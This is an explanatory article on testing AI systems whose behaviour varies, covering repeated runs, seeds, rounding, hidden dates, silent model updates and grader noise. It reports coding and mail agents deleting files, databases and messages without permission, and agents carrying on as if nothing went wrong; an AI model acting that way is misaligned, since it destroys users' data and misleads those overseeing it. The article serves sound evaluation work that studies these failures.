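# Testing AI systems whose behaviour varies: repeated runs, randomised inputs, changed conditions and adversarial probing

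## Behaviour that varies, and what a test of it can show

Testing an AI system means giving it tasks under known circumstances and checking what it does. Developers do this before they release a model, and outside evaluators and auditors do it to judge whether a system is fit for some use. Most of their habits come from ordinary software testing, where testers can learn a lot from a single result. A program that sorts a list correctly today will sort the same list correctly tomorrow, provided nobody changes the program or the machine it runs on. Some programs vary because they depend on the clock or the network, but engineers regard that as a fault and try to remove it.

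A language model's behaviour varies in normal use. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands and editing files. It uses the results of each action to choose the next, so a one-word difference early on can grow into a different plan. The same agent may do the same job well on one run and badly on another. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, concludes that a test outcome is an observation of a random process and not necessarily a fixed property of the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point, describing one run as "one draw".

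A model's score on a single task can vary greatly between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which sets agents to work in business software, reports a model that scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one attempt and 0.10 in another. Averages over many tasks vary less, but still enough to mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 programming problems of a standard benchmark, SWE-Bench-Verified, ten times in each of several configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an announced improvement of two or three points, measured in one pass, could be luck. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises software teams to track pass rates over batches rather than block a code change on one evaluation run.

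### Cases, runs and conditions

An engagement is a piece of evaluation or audit work, with agreed scope, access and time, that ends in a reported conclusion. It can include both evaluation and verification. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses properties of a system or the organisation behind it, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true.

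Within an engagement, a case is one task or prompt the tester gives the system, and a run is one execution of a case under one set of conditions. A condition is anything around the case that can differ between runs: the tools, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the permissions, the resources, or signs that this is a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial". Milletarì and Kundu's *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls them an "instance" and a "sample".

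The harness is the software that presents cases to a model, gives it tools and memory, and records what it does. Anthropic separates the part that runs and grades the tests from the part that lets the model act. The word "harness" covers both parts, and a change to either can change a result. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, names each agent after its model but warns that it measures the harness as well as the model.

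Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, its answers can vary between runs, mostly because of how the computers serving it do their arithmetic. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues ran at temperature zero solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the pass. Nondeterminism means getting different outputs from what the tester regards as the same input and conditions.

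The failure rate is the probability that a run shows the unwanted behaviour, for a stated population of cases and conditions. People tend to leave out the population and conditions, but the rate depends on them. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time at a hard task and 80% of the time at an easier one. If three quarters of its work is the hard task, it succeeds in 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35% of runs, and so fails in 65%. If the work is split evenly, the same agent fails in 50%.

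### Four assistants that delete files

Deleting files without permission is a convenient failure to study because it is easy to recognise and does happen. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a Replit agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. In the user reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses, the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable in 40% of the cases with a known outcome.

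*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) supplies a workable definition, in which the tester compares the files from before and after a run and marks the run if at least one original file is gone and nobody asked for its removal. The comparison does not rely on the agent's own account. This matters because in 68% of the reports where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could establish the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. The definition also applies whether or not the agent finished its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the usual capability tests score only the finished task, so they miss a run in which the agent completes the work but takes unauthorised actions along the way. One limit of the definition is that it counts runs rather than damage, so losing an old log file counts as much as losing a company's accounts.

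Now take four imaginary assistants.

- A deletes files without permission in 2% of runs of every case.
- B does so in every run of 2% of cases, and never in the others.
- C does so in every run under a condition that holds in 2% of deployments, and never elsewhere. (A deployment is one installation of the assistant, with its own settings, tools and files.)
- D does so only for inputs that someone has searched for, such as an odd form of words that no ordinary user would type.

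Assistants A, B and C all have an average failure rate of 2%, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them. Let *f* be the probability of a deletion on a given case under a given condition. For A, *f* is always 0.02. For B, *f* is 1 on 2% of cases and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. For C, the same calculation applies to deployments instead of cases, assuming all deployments are equally busy.

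They need different tests. Suppose the tester does 50 runs, draws cases and deployments at random, and has their own set-up, which happens to lack the condition that triggers C. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one deletion in the 50 runs. The 64% figure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, where 0.98⁵⁰ is the chance that 50 independent draws all produce no deletions.

| Assistant | 50 runs of one case, tester's own set-up | One run of each of 50 cases, tester's own set-up | One run of each of 50 cases, each in a different deployment |
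|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| B | 2% | 64% | 64% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| D | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Repetition finds A. It is nearly useless against B, because the tester has probably picked one of the 98% of cases on which B is harmless, and the fiftieth run of such a case adds nothing to the first. Varied cases find B. Neither helps with C until the tester varies the conditions as well. (Had the tester's set-up contained the condition by chance, C would have deleted files in every run, and the tester would have reported a failure rate of 100%.)

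The design in the right-hand column detects all three assistants equally well but cannot distinguish them, because each should produce about one deletion in 50 runs. To distinguish them, the tester has to rerun the case that failed. Twenty more runs of that case in the same deployment will most likely produce no deletions if the assistant is A, and twenty if it is B or C. The tester can then separate B from C by running the case in other deployments, where B still deletes and C does not. Many benchmarks never take these steps. *FrontierCS 2*, for example, runs each task once per agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same criticism of accuracy scores, which cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

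The distinction affects how each system can be fixed. B's owner can stop giving it the kind of task that causes trouble, and C's owner can correct the setting. A's owner can do neither and needs a check before every deletion.

Real incidents often look like C. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who gave a coding agent eleven repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved a test folder with 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location, here the live files. The agent followed them during a clean-up and deleted 48,218 files it should have left alone. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a safety researcher at Meta tried the mail agent OpenClaw on a test account, where it worked correctly, and then connected it to her real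 inbox, where it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reports her explanation, which was that the agent had summarised its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait for approval. If she was right, further trials would not have exposed the fault unless the history was long enough to need summarising.

Real systems seldom match any one of the four assistants exactly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered edits that the user had made in the meantime. This condition raises the failure rate, but not to 1, so the behaviour combines features of A and C. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found that every publicly reported deletion by a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from users who had given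 it full access with no sandbox (a closed-off area in which a program can do no outside harm). The pattern is suggestive, but a failure rate can't be calculated from public complaints because they don't include the number of runs that went well.

Random sampling from ordinary use will practically never find D's failures, however the tester arranges the runs, so someone has to search for them deliberately. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) illustrates what such a search can find. It consists of the 150 candidate tasks that ranked highest for drawing harmful actions out of coding agents, and about half of the harms involve deleting, wiping or truncating something.

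### Three questions that one score blurs

People who ask whether an assistant handles files safely may want to know how often it fails in use, whether anyone can make it fail, or whether it behaves the same way each time. Reporting a single score makes it easy to confuse these three questions.

Only runs that resemble real use can show how often the system fails in use. The rate is 2% for A, B and C. For D it is close to zero if nobody searches for inputs that cause failure, but it could be almost anything if somebody does, because an attacker who finds one such input can send it a thousand times. D therefore has no defined failure rate until the tester states who will be using it.

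One deletion is enough to show that a system can be made to fail, and all four assistants would meet that standard. But finding a failure is little evidence of how common such failures are. In *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain computer infrastructure, a review of the action logs from 515 trials found three destructive operations on file systems. *InfraBench* does not report this as a rate of 0.6%, because the logs covered some agents better than others. It calls the counts audit evidence "rather than a calibrated risk rate". The same caution applies to *VeriHarm-Bench*, where an agent's share of harmful runs describes its behaviour on tasks selected for causing harm.

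A system is consistent if it behaves the same way each time, and A and B differ in this respect. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome by running each case several times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the share *p* of runs that succeed, and averaging over cases. The result is 1 when every run of a case ends the same way and 0 when the runs split evenly. If success means leaving the files alone, A has *p* = 0.98 on every case and scores 0.92, while B has *p* = 0 or *p* = 1 on every case and scores 1. An assistant that deleted files in every run of every case would also score 1. Consistency is useful because a predictable fault is easier to guard against, but it is not evidence of safety, which Rabanser and colleagues score separately. Their study also excludes deliberate attacks, so a system like D could score very well on all their measures.

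### What an engagement gets to see

Testers see only a small fraction of what a system will do in use. Suppose the tester has 500 runs and the assistant will then do a million jobs. At a failure rate of 2%, the tester can expect about ten runs with a deletion, and the users 20,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, the users can still expect about ten, but the tester has a 99.5% chance of seeing none, and would then have to work out how much evidence a clean record provides.

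How the tester divides the 500 runs among cases matters as much as the number of runs. Running one randomly chosen case 500 times would measure A's failure rate fairly well, but would have a 98% chance of missing B's failures entirely. Even 10,000 runs of that case would not reduce that chance. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The same holds for an unrepresentative mix of conditions.

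Systems also change after testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to come with explicit assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For an assistant like C, the report would have to name the set-ups in which the tester ran it, because a customer with a different set-up learns rather little from the result.

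## Why the same input gives different outputs

Two runs that look identical to the tester may differ in ways the tester can't see. The model may draw different random numbers, the server may add numbers in a different order, and the model's input may include a new date that the tester didn't type. The provider may have updated the model, or a web page that the agent reads may have changed. The grader, the person or program that decides whether a run was acceptable, may also judge the same behaviour differently.

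A tester's options for each source of variation depend largely on who runs the model. The tester can hold some sources constant and can at least record others so that readers know which results are comparable. If neither is possible, the tester can only run the test enough times to see how far the results scatter.

| Source of variation | Tester runs the model | Provider runs the model |
|---|---|---|
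| Deliberate sampling | Fix | Fix if the provider offers the setting, otherwise sample |
| Rounding in the arithmetic | Fix, at a cost in speed | Sample |
| Hidden text in the input | Fix | Record the date and sample over several days |
| Model updates | Fix, by keeping a copy of the model | Record the version name and watch for changes |
| Tools and web pages | Fix with saved copies, otherwise record and sample | The same |
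| Grader | Fix if a simple program can do the grading, otherwise sample | The same |

### Sampling on purpose

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software converts these scores into the probabilities used to pick one, with a formula called the softmax. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%.

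A random-number generator then picks a token according to these probabilities. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series of numbers.

Random sampling usually causes more variation than the other sources, at least in the wording of answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts to two small models. At temperature zero, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for one model and 9% for the other. At 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

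Testers who run a model on their own machines can switch sampling off or fix the seed, but a provider's service may not allow this. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared how several models make investment decisions, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, did not accept a temperature setting.

### Rounding and server load

The variation that remains at temperature zero begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

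The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can work out a whole sum for one request. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The same request can therefore give slightly different results depending on how many other people are using the service.

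*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that nearly all LLM services vary at temperature zero mainly because their calculations lack batch invariance, which means that the result for one request can depend on how many others the server processes with it. A common explanation had blamed the processor's cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, although many cores share the work.

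To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on the processor) with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

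The repair slows the software. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the ordinary software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The repair also works only within one type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different chips, and proposes a method that would make the results match to the last bit.

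Such a small error can change an answer when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A model that always takes the most probable token writes "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and everything after that word may differ too.

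In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly, running four open models on four types of chip in batches of 2 to 16 requests and repeating each configuration 50 times. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This is because the same change in token scores has less effect after the softmax when a probability is near 0 or 1. With only two candidate tokens, a change of 0.05 in the difference between their scores raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.512, but raises 0.99 only to 0.9905. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models give less stable answers because they have more near-ties between tokens or write longer answers, and that a tester might estimate how prone a model is to this variation from the probabilities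 in a single run.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so their answers tend to be long. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary models at temperature zero, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, while the ordinary models had standard deviations below 2 points. Later papers tend to quote the 9.15-point figure as accuracy varying "by up to 9%", which understates the variation, because the gap between the best and worst set-ups must be wider than the standard deviation.

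However, a single problem is worth 3.3 points on a test this short. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though its text differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems. Most of those differences in wording evidently did not affect the score. When Yuan and colleagues did the arithmetic with 32 bits per number instead of the usual 16, only 2.2% of the answers differed, but this doubles the memory and time needed. They also offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

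Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Both groups' explanations are tentative. For now, testers can't assume that either larger or smaller batches are safer.

It is doubtful whether rounding matters much once the tester samples at a normal temperature. Yuan and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.7 and the usual precision, the average of 16 runs on AIME'24 varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points. They attribute this largely to rounding, but ordinary sampling could produce as much variation. With 30 problems and 16 runs of each, chance alone can give a standard deviation of up to √(0.25/480), or 2.3 points.

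### Text the tester never wrote

Many models receive the current date in their system prompt without the user seeing it, so a tester who sends the same question on Monday and Tuesday has sent two different inputs.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, measured how the date in the system prompt affects test scores. They gave nine open models questions from six standard datasets, whose answers did not depend on the date, and changed only the date in the prompt, using every day of 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 14 on school mathematics and 7 on programming. On one knowledge test, changing the date from 26 June to 27 June moved the top model to second place. No date was good for all models, or even for one model on all datasets, so a tester cannot solve the problem by choosing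 a favourable date.

These figures are the extremes of a year, and two ordinary days differ by much less. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of 366 days is about five times the average gap between two days picked at random. The 14-point swing would then mean that two days typically differ by less than 3 points, which is still as large as many announced improvements.

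Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also say that the date matters more than batch size, precision or type of chip. They base this on one model and one dataset, where the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of the mean across dates and 0.61% across batch sizes. Rewording the system prompt in six ways also gave 0.78%, which suggests that any change to that text affects the model, not just a change of date.

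The accuracy of the one commercial model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, varied by up to 4 points from day to day over a week in December 2025, but two tests on the same day always gave identical scores. The date is a plausible cause, but OpenAI could have changed something else on the service that week. Such a change could not have affected the tests on open models.

Testers who run the model themselves can delete the date or keep it constant. Those who use a provider's service can record the date and spread the runs over several days, so that the result does not depend on a single date.

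### Models and web pages that change

A provider can also change the model itself, its system prompt, its safety filter or the rules that decide which model answers which request. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a resulting change in behaviour a silent update unless the provider discloses it and ties it to a named version and date. All nine providers they examined offered names that identify a version, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model behind the name was the one in the published safety tests. One name, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Such a check is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code computed from its contents, which lets a tester confirm that the model has not changed.

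Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Because rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate, they looked for lasting shifts in the averages. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on the 19 that belonged to OpenAI. They counted only large shifts, so they may have missed small ones. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also requires token probabilities, which fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach provided. But it costs only about 14 cents per endpoint per year, so a tester can easily afford to run it throughout an engagement.

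Even the same dated version of a model can respond differently to the same input over time. Facchini asked one dated version of GPT-4.1 to decide on investments in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university. Facchini sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them a year later with byte-for-byte identical prompts. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size, and the overall pattern of bias differed significantly. The cause remains unknown. Facchini could not repeat the tests in the same way on the three other models from the first round, because two had been retired and the hosting company used for the third no longer offered it.

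Agents that use the web can get different results on the same task because the pages they visit change. According to *WebForge* (2026), an earlier project found that 12% of the tasks it sampled from a well-known web benchmark had expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that results on live websites depend on the agent's location, the time of day and temporary server faults. As *TimeWarp* (2026) notes, changes to a page's data sometimes change the correct answer too, and the tester then marks a good run as a failure. Testing on saved copies of the pages removes these problems, but it doesn't expose the agent to the changes and faults it would meet on the live web.

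Testers also need to restore files between runs. If an assistant deletes a folder in one run and the tester does not restore it, the next run starts without that folder.

### Noise in the grader

Testers often use a second language model as the grader because it can read thousands of answers cheaply, but the grader's judgements vary between runs too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of several graders gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases in a set of conversations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each response at a temperature of 0.7 and found that at least a fifth of the scores differed from the most frequent one.

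Averaging over many cases removes much of this noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one grader repeat its scoring of 200 answers per task ten times. The remaining uncertainty was small enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the usual gap between models ranked next to each other.

Averages help less when failures are rare. If an assistant deletes files in 2% of runs, and the grader misses a tenth of those deletions and reports a deletion in 1% of the clean runs, the reported rate will be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%, and about a third of the reported deletions never happened. More runs will only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. The tester can fix this for deletions by having a program compare the files before and after each run, which always gives the same verdict. No such program exists for faults such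 as rudeness or bad advice.

A tester can measure the grader's noise separately by having it grade the same stored run several times. This reveals inconsistency but not bias, because a grader can repeat the same mistake every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore assesses a grader's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. A commercial grading model can also change without notice, so *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search results, records its grader's scores over time and checks them for drift.

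### Should the tester fix the seed?

With so many sources of variation, it is tempting to remove as many as possible. Yuan and colleagues observe that many researchers report a single run with a fixed seed, mainly to save computing time. The practice also has an argument behind it, which goes roughly like this:

1. A test result should depend on the system and the case, and not on luck.
2. If the tester fixes the seed or sets the temperature to zero, the same case always produces the same run.
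3. Any difference between two results must then come from a real change in the system or the case.
4. The random variation that the tester has removed contains nothing worth knowing.
5. So the tester should fix the seed and run each case once.

The second premise is false for most commercial services because of rounding, but testers can make it true on their own hardware by using batch-invariant kernels. The third premise also requires the model to stay the same, and Abraham and Bucknall stress that neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed ensures this. A tester who keeps a copy of the model can meet that requirement.

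The fourth premise is the important one, and it is wrong for any system that people will use with sampling switched on. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model defines a range of possible outputs and their probabilities, and that a deterministic test shows only one of them. Users collectively encounter the whole range. Joshi and colleagues report that dangerous outputs appeared only when they sampled repeatedly and also varied the prompts. Because the prompts varied too, their experiments don't isolate the effect of sampling.

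Assistant A deletes files in 2% of runs of every case. Suppose that at some step in each run it either keeps a file or deletes it, and that the token that starts the deletion has a probability of 2%. At temperature zero, A always takes the more probable token, so it will never delete a file, however many cases the tester runs. The tester will report that A is safe, but users who run it at a normal temperature will lose files in 2% of runs.

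A fixed seed at a normal temperature does no better. Say the generator produces a number between 0 and 1 at that step, and A deletes the file if the number is below 0.02. If the step comes at the same point in every run, the same seed produces the same number each time. With 98% of seeds A will look perfectly safe, and with the other 2% it will delete files in every run. No seed gives the true rate. In practice the step comes earlier in some cases than in others, so the results will be more mixed. But fifty repeats of one case with one seed are still a single observation. (For assistant B, which always fails on certain cases and never on others, the fourth premise is true and one run per case is enough.)

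Defenders of determinism reasonably reply that a tester who has found a failure needs to see it again. Suppose A deletes a folder in the 37th of 50 runs. If the tester knows the seed and controls the hardware, they can replay that run, look at what A read just before the deletion, and change one thing at a time. Otherwise they will need another 50 runs, on average, to see the next deletion. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, checking that an update has not broken anything, and some audits.

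The two sides are compatible, because a tester can give each run its own seed and record it. Fifty runs then yield 50 separate observations, any of which can be replayed. Batch-invariant kernels allow this, since they only ensure that the seed alone decides the draw, whatever else the server is doing. Joshi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at such kernels, but their objection applies to testers who rely on a single run.

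Replay is much weaker as proof that a repair worked. If A's owner rewrites its instructions, all the probabilities shift a little, and the 37th seed may lead to a quite different run. That run will most likely contain no deletions even if the new instructions achieved nothing, because 98% of A's runs had none before the change. To find out whether the deletion rate has fallen, the tester needs to run A on a new set of seeds.

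## Repeating the same test

Repeating a case with fresh seeds measures how often the system fails on that case, but testers usually need to know how often it fails across many cases. With 500 runs, a tester can run 500 cases once each, 50 cases ten times each, or one case 500 times. The computing bill is about the same for all three, but the precision of the estimated failure rate across cases can differ by a factor of twenty.

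### The variance of an average

Suppose a tester picks *T* cases at random and runs each one *K* times, recording 1 if a deletion occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers estimates the failure rate. This estimate varies with the cases picked and from one set of runs to the next. Its variance, the average squared distance from the true rate, can be derived in four steps.

1. On one particular case, the assistant deletes files with probability *p*. A single run then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).
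2. The average of *K* independent runs of that case has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*.
3. Some cases are riskier than others, so *p* itself varies. Let *b* be the variance of *p* from case to case (the between-case variance), and let *w* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all cases (the within-case variance). The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to *b* + *w*/*K*.
4. Averaging over *T* independently chosen cases divides this by *T*.

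The variance of the estimate is therefore (*b* + *w*/*K*)/*T*. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the estimate's error. More runs per case reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both.

Assistants A and B both delete files in 2% of runs. A has a 2% chance of deleting files on every case, so *b* = 0 and *w* = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. B always deletes files on 2% of cases and never on the rest, so *b* = 0.0196 and *w* = 0. With 50 cases and ten runs of each, A's standard error is √(0.0196/500), or 0.6 percentage points. B's is √(0.0196/50), or 2.0 points, which is as large as the failure rate.

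Most real systems probably lie between the two. The table also includes an assistant that deletes files in 20% of runs on a tenth of the cases and never on the others, so its average is also 2%. For this assistant, *b* = 0.0036 and *w* = 0.016.

| Design (500 runs) | Standard error for A | In-between assistant | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case, 500 runs | 0.6 points | 6.0 points | 14.0 points |
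| 10 cases, 50 runs each | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 50 cases, 10 runs each | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 500 cases, 1 run each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more cases never makes the estimate worse. Repeating cases makes sense when new ones are expensive, or when the tester wants to know which of the three kinds of assistant this is. One run per case can't distinguish them, because the bottom row is the same for all three.

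A tester can estimate the standard error without knowing *b* and *w* in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the runs of each case and then working only with those *T* averages. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*T*, and it includes both kinds of variation.

Two records of 50 cases, with ten runs per case, can each contain ten deletions but have different standard errors. If all ten deletions come from one case, the case averages are one 1 and forty-nine 0s, and the standard error is 2.0 points. If ten different cases have one deletion each, the standard error is 0.6 points. Someone who pooled each record's 500 runs and treated them as independent would report 0.6 points for both.

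To separate the two components, the tester first estimates the within-case variance, *w*, as the average over cases of *K*/(*K* − 1) × *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), where *p̂* is the share of a case's runs that contain a deletion. The estimate of the between-case variance is the variance of the case averages minus *w*/*K*, because those averages also contain run-to-run noise. In the second record this gives 0.0016 − 0.0020, which is slightly negative. A true variance can't be negative, so the tester sets the estimate to zero and concludes that the record gives no sign of differences between cases.

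### How much repetition can buy

Even with infinitely many runs per case, the variance is still *b*/*T*. Compared with a single run per case, repetition can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most (*b* + *w*)/*b*, or 1 + *w*/*b*. This limit is 1 for B, which means repetition does not reduce the variance, and 5.4 for the in-between assistant, while A has no limit.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the ceiling for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. The summary figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent. For the other 14, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Because the width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model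 and by 23% at most. Repetition would help so little because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, which left no variation to average out.

The ceiling varies from test to test. It is 3 in Miller's hypothetical test, whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain to be answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and expect a higher ceiling on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

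Agents have more opportunities to go wrong than a model that writes one short program, and their results on a given task do seem to vary more. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration five times, using a mid-range model chosen because it was likely to show such variation. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran agents ten times on 500 programming tasks, can also be used to calculate a ceiling. When the tasks stay the same, the variance between whole passes is *w*/500. One agent averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which puts *w* at about 0.11 and the ceiling at about 2. A stronger agent averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which puts its ceiling at about 1.4. These figures are rough, since a standard deviation from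 ten passes can easily be off by a quarter.

All these measurements concern success at solving tasks, and rare misbehaviour may divide up quite differently. If a system's deletions happen mostly by chance, as A's do, its ceiling will be far higher than any that Zhou and colleagues measured.

The best number of runs also depends on cost. If a case costs *c* times as much to write and check as it does to run once, the variance for a given budget is smallest at *K* = √(*cw*/*b*). On the LeetCode problems, five runs would be best only if a problem cost roughly 73 to 88 times as much as a run. If a good file-handling case, with a realistic folder and a checked set of instructions, costs 100 times as much as a run, the tester should run it about six times at the typical ratio from the LeetCode study, or 21 times for the in-between assistant. Zhou and colleagues found that doing too many runs reduces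 precision only slightly, so a tester who is unsure can err on the high side.

They also conclude that on their benchmark the main reason to repeat the test was to estimate *b* and *w*, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs for this. Such a pilot gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. When they estimated the ceiling from half of the problems and compared it with the other half, the typical error was about 0.2, while the median ceiling was only 0.34 above 1. This is still accurate enough to distinguish an assistant like A from one like B, provided that the pilot includes some failures.

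Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repetition, although it makes runs of the same case agree. In his example with evenly spread questions, *b* is 1/12 and *w* is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. If each question has two possible answers and the temperature is zero, the model always gives its more probable answer. It then gets each question either always right or always wrong, so *w* falls to zero and *b* rises to 1/4. The variance of a single pass is still 1/4, but repetition can no longer reduce any of it.

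### These cases, or cases like them

The formula treats the cases as a random sample from a larger population. Sometimes the tester only wants to know how the system does on a particular set of cases, for example to check whether an update has broken anything. The cases are then fixed, so the between-case term drops out and the variance is *w*/(*KT*).

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose B deletes files in every run of one case out of 50, and in no run of the other 49. Its failure rate on those 50 cases is exactly 2%, because B does the same thing each time. As an estimate of B's failure rate in general, 2% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

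In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. A tester can report the same percentage for both but needs a different interval for each. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

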